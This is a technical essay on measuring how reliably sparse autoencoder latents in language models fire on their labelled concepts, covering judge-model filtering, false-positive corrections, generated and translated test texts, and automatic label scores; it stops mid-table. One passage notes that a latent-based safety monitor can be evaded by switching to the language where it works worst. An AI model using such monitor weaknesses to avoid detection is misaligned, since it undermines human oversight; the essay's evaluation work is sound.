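In July 2024, Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson of Anthropic had a judge model rate how relevant the concept is to each piece of ordinary text. The latent's sensitivity is the share of highly rated pieces on which it fires. They chose filtering over having a model write new examples because a judge only has to recognize the concept, whereas a model writing examples has to produce all the ways the concept comes up, in the right proportions. Tian and colleagues later found that having a model write examples is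 more efficient. Turner and colleagues ask readers to treat their results like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting.

### How the judge rated the snippets

The judge is instructed to write out its reasoning and then score the concept's relevance from 0 to 10. The score should reflect how often the text mentions or alludes to the concept and how central the concept is to the text's overall meaning. Unlike the 0-to-3 specificity scale, this one ignores where in the text the latent fired. A text about a family holiday that names the Golden Gate Bridge once would get a low score.

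Turner, Jermyn and Batson first compared ratings from several versions of Claude on snippets where the brain sciences latent had fired. The ratings correlated highly and few differed by more than two points, although Claude 3 Haiku tended to give all-or-nothing scores. Manual checks were also reassuring. But the concept is present in most snippets where this latent fires, so the comparison couldn't measure how often the judge mislabels unrelated text as brain science, which is the most important error when a concept is rare.

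Claude 3.5 Sonnet then rated 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens for each of the four concepts in the earlier specificity test. The main results use only the snippets rated 9 or 10. A latent counted as firing if it was active on any token in the snippet.

### Most relevant snippets went undetected

The 160,000 snippets, about 20 million tokens in total, included too few about the Golden Gate Bridge to test that latent. The other three latents did not fire on most of the snippets that the judge had rated highly relevant. For example, the brain sciences latent did not fire on a snippet about molecules that stop nerve fibres from growing through scar tissue in the central nervous system. The judge gave this snippet a 10, and it seems clearly to be about neuroscience.

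The tourist attractions latent missed a narrator's account of the history of Angkor Wat. The judge gave the passage a 9 but noted that it doesn't explicitly discuss tourism. The concept in the prompt was "Monuments and popular tourist destinations", which covers a monument even if nobody in the text is visiting it.

Anthropic also counted how many of the relevant snippets each latent in the autoencoder fired on. The three labelled latents ranked in the top 0.1% to 10%, but a latent can reach the top 10% by firing on just a few snippets, because a typical latent fires on hardly any. Up to about 300 latents fire on an average token, so at most about 38,000 can fire anywhere in an average snippet, which is less than 4% of an autoencoder with a million latents.

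The highest-ranked latents were not always good matches either. For brain sciences, the top latent seems to fire on descriptions of experimental methods in studies with human subjects, which may or may not involve the brain. The top latent for transit infrastructure was so hard to interpret that its label is "unknown". The best result was for tourist attractions. Latent 1M/11480, which responds to descriptions of the history of tourist attractions, fired on every snippet rated 9 or more but missed some with lower ratings.

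This kind of ranking favours latents that fire often. A latent that fires on 1% of all tokens, scattered at random, would fire in 72% of 128-token snippets on any subject. A fairer ranking would compare each latent's firing rate on relevant snippets with its rate on random ones.

Picking the best of a million latents also inflates its measured sensitivity, especially if the test set is small. If only ten snippets had passed the cut-off, a latent with a true sensitivity of 80% would have an 11% chance of firing on all ten. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes the same effect in image models, where a larger pool of latents makes a chance match with a human annotation more likely. Testing 1M/11480 on new snippets would show how much of its perfect score was due to chance.

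Turner, Jermyn and Batson also plotted which of the relevant snippets each of the 50 most responsive latents fired on. The firings formed bands, with different groups of latents active on different groups of snippets. They take this as a sign that the filter had collected several types of snippet, which the model represents in very different ways. The image study found something similar with bird photographs that people annotated for attributes such as underpart colour. A group of complementary latents matched an attribute better than any single latent did, although adding latents without regard to their relevance steadily worsened the match.

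Other latents may cover the instances that one latent misses, so a latent's low sensitivity doesn't show that the autoencoder has failed to capture the concept. But Turner, Jermyn and Batson could not account for every clear instance even by combining several interpretable latents.

### False positives outnumber a rare concept

Suppose a concept is present in 0.1% of the 160,000 snippets, or 160 snippets. A seemingly accurate judge that recognizes 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 144 real instances and 1,598 false ones. Of the flagged snippets, a perfect latent would fire on only the 144 real instances, so its sensitivity would appear to be about 8%.

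In general, let $\pi$ be the share of flagged snippets that really contain the concept. Like a latent's specificity, it depends on the base rate. If the latent has a true sensitivity of $s$ and fires on a share $u$ of the wrongly flagged snippets, its measured sensitivity will be about

$$\pi s + (1-\pi)\,u$$

With the same judge, $\pi$ is 91% for a concept with a base rate of 10%, 48% at 1% and 8% at 0.1%. Raising $\pi$ to 90% at the 0.1% base rate would require a judge that wrongly flags only about one snippet in 10,000.

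Few judges are likely to be that careful. In the comparison by Puri and colleagues, GPT-4o mini disagreed with GPT-4o on 6.6% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as absent, though this includes texts that GPT-4o mini moved only to the middle grade. Oikarinen and colleagues measured an error rate of about 13% among human crowdworkers, and they warn that even a small error rate produces more false positives than true positives when a concept is rare.

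False positives probably don't explain most of Anthropic's results. People spot-checked the snippets that the latents had missed and agreed that they were highly relevant. For tourist attractions, there is also evidence from 1M/11480, a latent for the history of tourist attractions. It fired on every snippet, which would be unlikely if most of them were unrelated to the topic. For brain sciences and transit infrastructure, the only evidence is the spot checks, which are weaker evidence than a measured error rate.

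### Using a stricter cut-off

The simplest fix is to keep only the highest ratings, as Anthropic did. The error rates below are invented to illustrate the usual trade-off.

| Lowest rating kept | Real instances flagged | False ones flagged | Apparent sensitivity of a perfect latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 144 (90%) | 1,598 (1%) | 8% |
| 7 | 120 (75%) | 160 (0.1%) | 43% |
| 9 | 80 (50%) | 16 (0.01%) | 83% |

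The strictest cut-off removes nearly all the false positives, but also half of the real instances. With Anthropic's prompt, the lost instances would mostly be texts that mention the concept briefly or treat it as a side issue. Latents may well miss these more often, as 1M/11480 did, so a strict cut-off can make a latent look more sensitive than it is.

A better approach is to have someone read the flagged snippets at each level of rating, without knowing whether the latent fired, and to calculate sensitivity from the ones that really contain the concept. Reading all 1,742 would take about two working days at 30 seconds each. Suppose it gave these results for an imperfect latent:

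| Rating | Snippets | Really contain the concept | Latent fires on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | 96 | 80 | 72 |
| 7–8 | 184 | 40 | 20 |
| 5–6 | 1,462 | 24 | 4 |
| 0–4 | 158,258 | 16 | not checked |

The latent's sensitivity is 90% among the top-rated snippets and 67% over all 144 confirmed instances. The 16 instances in the bottom row are too scattered to find by hand. Including them would put the sensitivity between 60%, if the latent missed them all, and 70%, if it fired on them all. In a real test the number of unflagged instances is unknown, so this range depends on an estimate of the judge's recall.

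If there are too many snippets to read them all, a random sample from each row is enough, as long as each row is weighted by the total number of snippets in it.

### Adding a second judge

A second judge can check everything the first one flags. If it has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it will keep about 130 of the 144 real instances and 16 of the 1,598 false ones. A perfect latent would then appear 89% sensitive.

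The improvement depends heavily on the two judges making independent errors. Two language models may, for example, both mistake a passage about artificial neural networks for one about neuroscience. If the second judge accepted half of the first one's false positives, a perfect latent would still appear only 14% sensitive. It therefore helps to use a different kind of model, or a person, as the second judge.

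Oikarinen and colleagues combine several people's ratings with Bayes' rule. If each rater is wrong with probability $\eta$, every "yes" multiplies the odds that the concept is present by $(1-\eta)/\eta$. With an error rate of 13%, the factor is about 6.7. Starting from a base rate of 0.1%, three "yes" ratings raise the probability to only 23%, and it takes five to pass 90%. A majority vote of three raters who all say yes would therefore accept a concept that is probably absent. In their experiments on image models, the Bayesian method needed about a fifth as many ratings as other ways of combining them to reach the same accuracy, when the starting odds for each picture came from an image-and-text model that takes little compute to run.

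The second judge should check all the flagged snippets, including those on which the latent fired. Checking only the apparent misses, which are the cases in dispute, would be similar to what medical researchers call discrepancy analysis. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate medical tests without a perfect reference, advises against discrepancy analysis because it gives biased estimates.

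Suppose a latent fires on 72 of the 144 real instances and on 160 of the 1,598 false positives. Checking only the snippets where it didn't fire would remove 1,438 false positives and leave 72 real misses. The other 160 false positives would still count as successes, so the latent's measured sensitivity would be 232 out of 304, or 76%, instead of 50%.

### Correcting the figure with a formula

If the researcher knows $f$, the share of snippets without the concept that the judge wrongly flags, a formula can remove the effect of these mistakes without anyone identifying them individually. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, tested a correction that Staquet and colleagues developed for medicine. Let $N$ be the number of snippets, $E$ the number the judge flags, $G$ the number on which the latent fires,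 and $A$ the number that are both flagged and fired on. The formula can then be written as

$$s = \frac{A - fG}{E - fN}$$

For the perfect latent, $A$ is 144, $G$ is 160 and $E$ is 1,742, so the numerator and denominator are both about 142 and the corrected sensitivity is 100%. The judge's recall doesn't appear in the formula because it reduces the numerator and denominator in the same proportion.

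The correction works well for common conditions. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues reanalysed clinical datasets, including one that compared a cell test for precancerous changes with a biopsy known to be imperfect. The correction raised the test's estimated sensitivity from 65% to 89%.

This correction is too fragile to use on its own for a rare concept. The denominator in the example is 1,742 minus 1,600, so a small error in $f$ changes the result greatly. If the researcher estimated $f$ at 0.9% instead of 1%, the perfect latent's sensitivity would be 47%. An estimate of 1.05% would give about 230%, and 1.1% would give a negative number. Hand-checking 2,000 snippets without the concept would give $f$ a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points, which is far too wide. In simulations by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues, the average corrected sensitivity was in the trillions at base rates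 of 1% and 2%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies a related correction to language-model judges. The correction estimates the base rate from the share of snippets the judge flags, using the same formula as the earlier correction for specificity. The paper also gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from estimating the judge's recall and $f$ on hand-labelled examples. For a rare concept, nearly all of that uncertainty comes from $f$, so most of the hand-labelling should go to snippets without the concept. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable with a weak judge, because it divides by the judge's recall minus $f$, which is then close to zero.

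These formulas are more useful with a strict cut-off. If only ratings of 9 and 10 count, the judge flags 96 snippets and the sensitivity formula subtracts only 16 of them. Even if the estimate of $f$ is 50% too high or too low, a perfect latent's corrected sensitivity stays between 91% and 111%. The result still applies only to the instances a strict judge would recognize, unless the latent is equally likely to fire on the others.

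The sensitivity formula also assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to the latent's. But a philosophy passage that the judge mistakes for brain science may well make the brain sciences latent fire too. In the medical simulations, every correction did poorly when the two tests' errors were clearly correlated. Reading the flagged snippets avoids this assumption for false positives, and is safer when there are only a few thousand snippets to read.

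### Later uses of judge models on a corpus

Puri and colleagues use a judge to rate corpus texts and calculate a score called responsiveness, which compares a latent's activations on texts with and without the labelled concept. This score doesn't measure sensitivity, because they choose the texts by how strongly the latent activates, taking some from the top and some from lower levels. The sample therefore can't show what share of the concept's ordinary instances the latent misses. Boggust and colleagues used the same score to evaluate labels written in their formal language.

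Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, come closer to Anthropic's method. They use latents to tag documents by topic and style, so a document lacks a tag it should have when a latent fails to activate on its concept. To check the tags, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether each document had the property in a latent's label, using three sets of 1,000 documents: general text, biology abstracts and GPT-5 chat responses.

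They sampled 100 latents that were active in more than 10% of the documents, which makes the base-rate problem much smaller. If a concept appears in 100 of 1,000 documents, the judge from the earlier example would flag 90 real instances and 9 false ones, so a perfect latent would appear 91% sensitive. But this excludes rare concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

Jiang and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. When they wrote new labels for each set of documents, latents from the larger model matched the judge's tags better on the GPT-5 responses, which resemble the chat data used to train both autoencoders. Model size made little difference on the general text and the abstracts.

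They report the match as an F1 score, which combines the two error rates into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{specificity} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

A latent with perfect specificity and 50% sensitivity scores 0.67, as does one with 50% specificity and perfect sensitivity. The improvement on chat responses could therefore mean fewer missed documents, fewer false tags or both.

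## Measuring sensitivity on newly written text

Filtering a corpus for a concept is difficult mostly because so much of the text doesn't contain it. A researcher can avoid the search by having a language model write new text that does. Ten such texts can replace many thousands of snippets, however rare the concept is.

### From fifteen examples to ten new texts

Tian and colleagues test each latent in four steps:

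1. They run 2 million tokens of ordinary text through the model and collect 15 passages on which the latent fires. Ten are the strongest, and the other five come from a random draw that favours strong firings.
2. They show these passages to GPT-4.1-mini, with the firing tokens marked, and ask for new texts that would make the same latent fire.
3. They run ten of the new texts through the model and the autoencoder.
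4. They count the share of the ten on which the latent fires, which is its sensitivity.

For a watermelon latent, the collected passages mention a $600 Densuke watermelon and a record of 9.1 pounds eaten in one sitting. The new texts include a sorbet recipe and a watermelon-eating competition at a birthday party.

GPT-4.1-mini is prompted to keep what the examples have in common and vary only what differs among them. If the examples share a topic but differ in tone, the new texts should do the same. All the texts for a latent come from a single request, because separate requests produced less varied texts.

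### Why the prompt leaves out the label

The prompt doesn't include the label, though many other tests start from one. *SAEExplainer* (2026), for example, gives a model the label and asks for varied sentences of 15 to 30 words that unambiguously match it. If the latent doesn't fire on those sentences, either the latent or the label could be at fault.

The "stop" unit from earlier fires only after a negated verb. A model given the label "stop" might write about a bus stop, and the unit would not fire. The unit's firing examples all contain a negated verb, so a model given those examples would write something like "she won't stop". The unit would score badly on the first set of texts and well on the second, which shows that the label is too broad and the unit itself is fine. If it scored badly on both sets, rewording the label would be unlikely to help.

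Tian and colleagues tried adding automatic labels to their prompt. The new texts became less likely to make the latent fire, apparently because some of the labels were too general and imprecise.

Leaving out the label means that the score no longer tests it. Tian and colleagues describe the result as sensitivity measured "as if we had a perfect explanation", one that covers text like the examples and nothing broader. Suppose a latent labelled "harmful requests" fires only on requests about weapons. All 15 examples will be about weapons, and so will the new texts. The latent could score 100% while missing every request about fraud. Anyone relying on a published label therefore also needs texts written from the label.

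### Interpretable latents with low sensitivity

Tian and colleagues' most detailed results come from a Gemma Scope autoencoder with a million latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They sampled 10,000 latents, and 2,061 passed their filters. Most of these had high sensitivity.

They also gave each latent an interpretability score, using the SAEBench test of how well its label predicts when it fires. Of the 1,347 latents that scored 0.9 or more, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Eight didn't fire on any of their ten texts.

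The count of 82 is less certain than the count of 23, because each latent had only ten texts. If all 1,347 latents had a true sensitivity of 80%, chance alone would give about 44 of them a score of 0.5 or less, but would be unlikely to give even one a score of 0.2 or less. The lowest scores therefore need another explanation, which is usually that the latent misses text very similar to its own examples. For three of the eight latents that never fired, Tian and colleagues suspect the problem lies in the texts, which began with the words that should have made the latent fire.

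Across all 2,061 latents, sensitivity correlated only weakly with interpretability (0.24) and hardly at all with how often the latent fires (−0.06) or how closely its decoder direction resembles another latent's (0.06). Tian and colleagues conclude that sensitivity is a separate aspect of a latent's quality. This is probably right, but noise in both scores also weakens the correlation. When they looked at latents with high sensitivity and low interpretability scores, most seemed interpretable, so the automatic interpretability scores were too low.

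### Checking that the new texts contain the concept

A low sensitivity score counts against a latent only if the new texts resemble its examples. To check this, Tian and colleagues had people compare 102 texts with examples from a latent, without telling them where each text came from. All the latents they used for this had interpretability scores of at least 0.9.

| Text shown | Number | Result |
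|---|---|---|
| New text on which the latent did not fire | 62 | 79% rated indistinguishable from the examples |
| Real example on which the latent fired | 24 | 83% rated indistinguishable |
| New text written for a different latent | 16 | all rated weakly related or unrelated |

Raters judged only one of the 62 missed texts to be unrelated. They also recognized the texts written for other latents, so they weren't accepting every text.

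The sample is small, so the 95% intervals are wide, at 67% to 87% for the missed texts and 64% to 93% for the real examples. The missed texts could therefore be noticeably worse than the real ones. But the scores would not change much even if a fifth of the misses weren't real instances. If a latent fires on five of ten texts and one of the five misses isn't a real instance, its sensitivity is 56% instead of 50%.

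Copying is another possible problem, since a latent will fire on a passage that repeats one of its examples. Tian and colleagues found that a new text and an example shared five or more consecutive tokens in 3.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for two real examples, so the model wasn't copying long passages. Two new texts for the same latent overlapped slightly more often, at 4.3%. The ten texts are therefore a little less varied than ten real ones would be, and the uncertainty is somewhat larger than the usual formula gives.

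About 30% of the new texts also have five or fewer tokens before the token that should make the latent fire. Latents failed more often on these texts but still fired on most of them, so the short openings probably lower the scores only slightly. Asking for an introductory sentence first would be an easy improvement.

### Wider autoencoders have less sensitive latents

Tian and colleagues repeated the test on 29 Gemma Scope autoencoders with different widths and L0 values. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 at a width of 65,000 and 0.85 to 0.87 at one million, the largest width. Absorption may explain part of the difference, since a wider autoencoder has more specific latents that can fire in place of a general one.

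Wider autoencoders might also contain a different mix of frequent and rare latents, so Tian and colleagues reweighted the latents to give every autoencoder the same mix. Sensitivity still declined with width. The decline also appeared in smaller autoencoders from SAEBench, which cover seven designs and two language models. It occurred even in Matryoshka autoencoders, which are meant to reduce the problems that come with greater width.

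An appendix table doesn't fit this decline, because it gives the average sensitivity of the filtered SAEBench latents as about 0.98 at every width. These figures probably show how often latents fired on their own shortened examples. The filter kept only latents that did so at least 90% of the time, which would produce an average of about 0.98.

Among Gemma Scope autoencoders of the same width, those with a higher L0 had slightly more sensitive latents. This makes sense because when more latents can fire on each token, each one can fire on weaker evidence.

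### The latents that the filters removed

These averages cover a minority of latents in most of the Gemma Scope autoencoders, because Tian and colleagues excluded latents that had too few firing examples or often failed to fire on their own shortened examples.

| Width | Latents excluded |
|---|---|
| 65,000 | 51% |
| 131,000 | 59% |
| 262,000 | 67% |
| 524,000 | 73% |
| 1 million | 79% |

Most of the excluded latents seem to have failed the filter that used shortened examples. In the widest autoencoders, an average of 2,278 latents reached that filter and 485 passed.

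The filter is reasonable for judging individual latents, but the averages can't be extended to the whole autoencoder. At a width of one million, the latents that passed had an average sensitivity of about 0.86. The average over all the latents could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.97, depending on the sensitivity of the 79% that didn't pass.

Filtering could also make the decline with width look larger or smaller, because the excluded latents might do well on longer passages or might be the least reliable ones. Tian and colleagues found the same decline when they made the filter stricter or more lenient, so the decline doesn't depend on the 90% cutoff. Testing latents on longer texts would be more informative.

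Rare latents are also missing, because a latent has to fire about once every 130,000 tokens to provide 15 examples in 2 million tokens. Many specific concepts are rarer than this, and generated text would be most useful for them.

### Keeping the meaning and changing the words

Another way to write new text is to reword a passage on which the latent fired. A latent that represents the passage's meaning should fire again, but one that represents a particular word or phrase may not.

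Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested this on TopK autoencoders for OpenAI's early language model GPT-2. They had GPT-4o paraphrase short texts and checked by hand that the meaning was the same. They then varied the autoencoder's width separately from $k$, the number of latents it keeps. They looked mainly at latents active between 0.5% and 5% of the time.

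| Setting | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|
| $k$ = 32 | 64.5% |
| $k$ = 64 | 59.1% |
| $k$ = 128 | 49.7% |
| width 3,072 | 57.5% |
| width 6,144 | 58.9% |
| width 12,288 | 57.0% |

This looks like the opposite of what Tian and colleagues found. Sensitivity falls as more latents fire and hardly depends on width.

This is probably because the two tests start from different firings. Tian and colleagues use mostly strong ones, whereas Huang and colleagues count every latent that is active on the original text, however weakly. Raising $k$ adds more latents that are barely above the cutoff, and a small change in wording is enough to drop them below it. The paraphrase removed 94% of the firings closest to the cutoff, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it. A higher $k$ can therefore make strong firings more likely to repeat while adding many weak ones that don't.

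The absence of a width effect is weaker evidence because the autoencoders were small. The largest was less than a fifth as wide as the narrowest Gemma Scope autoencoder in Tian and colleagues' comparison. When Huang and colleagues kept $k$ fixed and increased the width from 16,384 to 65,536 on the larger Gemma 2 9B, sensitivity fell slightly, from 67.2% to 64.7%. They averaged the activation vectors over each text before applying the autoencoder, so their percentages aren't comparable with results for single tokens.

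Adding even one word can turn off many latents. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared the latents active on a noun before and after adding adjectives. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so latents for shovels should keep firing on the noun. Typically, 20% to 60% of the latents active on the noun alone stopped firing, and more stopped as the phrase grew to five adjectives.

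Bolik and colleagues included every active latent, so this is not a miss rate for labels. Some of these latents may respond to a noun directly after "a", and those should stop firing when an adjective comes between the two. Repeating the comparison only on latents whose labels name the object would show how many misses are real.

### One language in two scripts

A paraphrase always changes the meaning a little, so when a latent fails to activate on one, it's hard to know whether the latent is insensitive or the change in meaning is responsible. Serbian allows a cleaner test because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a program can convert one into the other without changing a word. The two versions have no tokens in common, so a language model receives completely different input for the same text.

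Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, used 30 sentences to compare which latents were active in each script. The experiment covered five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, using autoencoders with 65,536 latents. The measure was Jaccard similarity, the number of latents active on both texts divided by the number active on at least one:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

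If both texts activate the same number of latents, the share of one text's latents that also fire on the other is $2J/(1+J)$. This share is easier to compare with sensitivity, so the last column gives it as an approximation.

| Texts compared | Jaccard similarity | Share that fire again |
|---|---|---|
| Same Serbian sentence in the other script | 0.58 | 73% |
| Serbian paraphrase in the same script | 0.54 | 70% |
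| Serbian paraphrase in the other script | 0.47 | 64% |
| Unrelated Serbian sentence in the other script | 0.28 | 44% |

Changing the script had slightly less effect than changing the words. The similarity between scripts rose with model size, from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest. But the last row shows that many latents fire on almost any Serbian sentence, which means that much of the 73% does not depend on the sentence's meaning.

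*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) reports a very different result for Gemma 2 2B. Text converted from other scripts to Latin letters shared few latents with the original. That comparison covered only latents associated with particular languages, which are the most likely to depend on script. The converted text was also often in a form people rarely write, whereas both Serbian scripts are in everyday use.

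### Do labels hold in other languages?

Sharing many latents doesn't guarantee that a latent labelled "diseases" will fire on a Serbian sentence about diseases. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations. Each sentence appeared in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote paraphrases, which native speakers checked and corrected.

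Karne looked for latents in Gemma 3 27B that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence. The two versions differ in language, script and wording, so a latent that fires on both probably responds to something in the meaning. Karne took the labels from Neuronpedia, a public directory of latents, and kept only latents whose labels described a topic or meaning. The table gives the share of cases in which one of these latents did not fire on another version of the same sentence.

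| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, latents missed the English paraphrase 7% of the time and the Serbian Cyrillic sentence 35% of the time. In one example, a latent labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. The smaller models showed the same pattern. In the last layer tested in the 1-billion-parameter model, latents missed 6% of English paraphrases and 54% of Serbian sentences.

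The measured gap between English and Serbian is probably too large, because Karne selected latents that had already fired on an English and a Russian version of the sentence. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, because Karne didn't use either Serbian version to select latents. The Cyrillic miss rate was about the same as the Latin one at layer 16 but 1.35 times as high at layer 53.

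Cyrillic letters alone can't explain this, because Russian uses them too and had far fewer misses. Karne suggests that latents are less reliable on forms of text that were rare in training. Russian makes up 6 to 7% of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, and Serbian less than 0.3%. About 70% of Serbian text online is estimated to be in Latin script. The explanation fits the order of the miss rates, but it is only a plausible guess because the comparison covers just four forms of text.

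### Misses that may not be misses

Karne counted a latent as firing only if it was active on the last token of the sentence. A latent labelled "mice" was counted as missing the Serbian Cyrillic version of a sentence about diabetic mice. The English version ends with "he added", so the latent may well have fired on the word for mice and stopped before the end. Karne applied the same rule to every language, so the comparison between languages is still useful, but counting firings anywhere in the sentence could give much lower miss rates.

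The label may also not fit the sentence. Karne read 60 of the missed sentences and found the labelled concept at least partly present in only 58% of them. For example, a latent labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiating with prisoners. Its failure to fire on the Serbian version was counted as a miss, although the sentence isn't about emergency preparedness. If anything, the English and Russian firings were false positives.

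To correct the miss rate, one would also need to know how often the concept is present when the latent does fire. Take the average Serbian miss rate at layer 53, which is 30%, and suppose the 58% applies there. If every sentence on which the latent fired contained the concept, the corrected miss rate would be

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.58}{0.30 \times 0.58 + 0.70} \approx 20\%$$

If only 58% of those sentences contained it, the rate would stay at 30%. Karne checked only the misses, so we can't tell which figure is closer to the true rate. The English figures would need the same correction. The experiment gives good evidence that the latents behave differently across languages, but weaker evidence about how often they miss the concept named in their label.

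### Stating a label's range

A label such as "diseases and conditions" doesn't mention a language, so readers will naturally assume that it applies to all of them. Karne argues that labels leave out the range over which a latent follows its concept. A more useful entry in a directory of latents might look like this invented one:

| Label | Diseases and conditions |
|---|---|
| Firing | any activation above zero, anywhere in the sentence |
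| English | fires on 93 of 100 sentences |
| Russian | fires on 85 of 100 |
| Serbian, Latin script | fires on 74 of 100 |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | fires on 65 of 100 |
| Other languages | not tested |

The last row matters because a label with no test results in Arabic or Hindi shouldn't be used to monitor text in those languages. For a safety monitor, the lowest sensitivity measured in any language is more important than the average, since someone trying to avoid detection could switch to the language where the latent works worst.

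Karne's data can't fill in such a table for individual latents. At layer 53, the analysis covered 1,392 latent-sentence pairs across 555 latents, or about 2.5 sentences per latent. Estimating one latent's sensitivity to within about ten percentage points takes around 100 sentences per language. A researcher could collect English sentences that contain the concept and have them translated, as long as someone checks the translations. Native speakers corrected 29% of the Serbian paraphrases in Karne's study, compared with 4% of the English ones.

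Karne also suggests drawing the examples for labels from several languages and flagging latents that behave inconsistently on equivalent texts. Using examples from several languages would probably make the labels more accurate, but it wouldn't make the latents more sensitive.

### Generated text or corpus text?

Testing on generated text takes far fewer resources and avoids most of the false positives. But a model may not write the different kinds of instance in their natural proportions, so Anthropic preferred filtering.

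Suppose 30% of a concept's instances in a corpus are passages mainly about it, and the other 70% are brief mentions. A latent fires on 95% of the first kind and 40% of the second, so its sensitivity on ordinary text is

$$0.30 \times 95\% + 0.70 \times 40\% \approx 57\%$$

If a model prompted to generate examples writes nine passages mainly about the concept for every one that mentions it briefly, the same latent will appear to have a sensitivity of about 90%. Prompts that ask for sentences clearly matching a label inflate the estimate further, because they discourage the brief or ambiguous mentions that a latent is most likely to miss.

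This may partly explain why Tian and colleagues report average sensitivities of 85% or more, while the three latents that Anthropic tested on a corpus missed most of the relevant snippets. The bigger reason is probably that the two groups defined the concept differently. Anthropic searched for everything that fitted a label, including kinds of text on which the latent may never fire, whereas Tian and colleagues asked for more text like the passages on which it had already fired.

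It makes sense to test on generated text first and move to a corpus only for the latents that pass. There is little point in searching thousands of snippets for harder examples if a latent often fails on clear new ones. For the latents that pass, a corpus test can show whether they also activate on brief mentions and unusual cases. Rewording or translating real passages is a useful compromise because the new texts keep roughly the same mix of instances as the originals. For concepts as rare as the Golden Gate Bridge, a corpus may contain too few instances to test or reword, so a test on generated text may be the only practical one. Its result should be reported as sensitivity on generated text.

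## Which errors automatic label scores detect

Researchers who label thousands of latents usually report an automatic score instead of measuring specificity and sensitivity. A language model, or sometimes a simple program, uses the label to predict where the latent fires, and the score measures how well the predictions match its actual activations.

A sample of texts that activate a latent can show that its label is too narrow. Detecting a label that is too broad requires texts that fit the label but don't activate the latent. A test with few or no such texts will score a broad label as highly as the right one.

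### Simulation

OpenAI introduced simulation scoring along with its neuron labels in 2023. A language model reads the label and predicts how strongly the neuron activates on each token in a set of passages. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real activations. Huang and colleagues, who audited these labels later that year, note that each score is calculated from ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random.

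Such a sample can expose a narrow label, at least among the strongest firings. It rarely exposes a broad one, as Gao and colleagues point out with the unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". In the unit's strongest passages, "stop" nearly always follows a negated verb, so a model that has only the label "stop" still picks the right tokens. The label loses points only if a random passage happens to contain another "stop". If 1% of passages do, the chance that at least one of the five does is

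$$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 4.9\%$$

In the other 95% of tests, "stop" scores as well as the correct label. A test would need about 300 random passages to have a 95% chance of including at least one counterexample. Huang and colleagues make the same argument about a hypothetical neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labeled "2000 and 2001". Half of what this label covers is wrong, but the label will probably get a perfect score.

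Simulation penalizes a broad label when the false alarms fall in a passage where the latent fires. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent labelled as firing on web addresses with query parameters. The simulating model had to predict which parts of each address made the latent fire, and the label scored only 0.19.

Gao and colleagues expect overly broad labels to become a bigger problem as autoencoders grow, because their latents become rarer and more specific. They found GPT-4 simulation far too expensive to run on enough text to catch such labels, so they used labels that a program can check.

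### Word patterns with wildcards

These labels come from a method that Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, developed for neurons. It turns passages on which a unit fires into short patterns of tokens:

1. Find the token with the strongest activation, and add the preceding tokens one at a time until the activation reaches at least half its original value.
2. Replace each remaining token with a meaningless padding token. If the activation hardly changes, that position becomes a wildcard.
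3. Swap the important tokens for likely substitutes suggested by a small language model, and keep the versions that still produce at least half the activation.
4. Merge the patterns into one structure that a program can match against any text.

For the "stop" unit, the result might include "don't stop", "can't stop" and "don't * stop", where the asterisk stands for any token. Gao and colleagues use an improved version that also checks whether a pattern depends on its position in the text.

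The program predicts that the latent fires wherever a pattern matches. Precision is the share of these predictions that are right, and recall is the share of real firings that the patterns predict. Both are measures of the label. As measures of the latent, precision is its sensitivity and recall is its specificity.

Foote and colleagues tested their patterns on passages like the ones used to build them. They took the 20 passages that activated each neuron most strongly, built the patterns from ten and tested them on the other ten, counting only activations above half the maximum. Each passage has 1,024 tokens, so the test includes text on which the neuron doesn't fire, but all of it comes from documents in which the neuron fires strongly. The pattern "stop" would lose precision only if those documents also used the word in other ways.

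Gao and colleagues instead sample firings at random, with up to 16 to build the patterns and another 16 to measure recall. For precision, they look at places where the patterns match. This covers both errors, because the matches include silent text that fits the label. They illustrate the range of results with two latents:

| | Precision (latent's sensitivity) | Recall (latent's specificity) |
|---|---|---|
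| Patterns for one latent | 0.97 | 0.56 |
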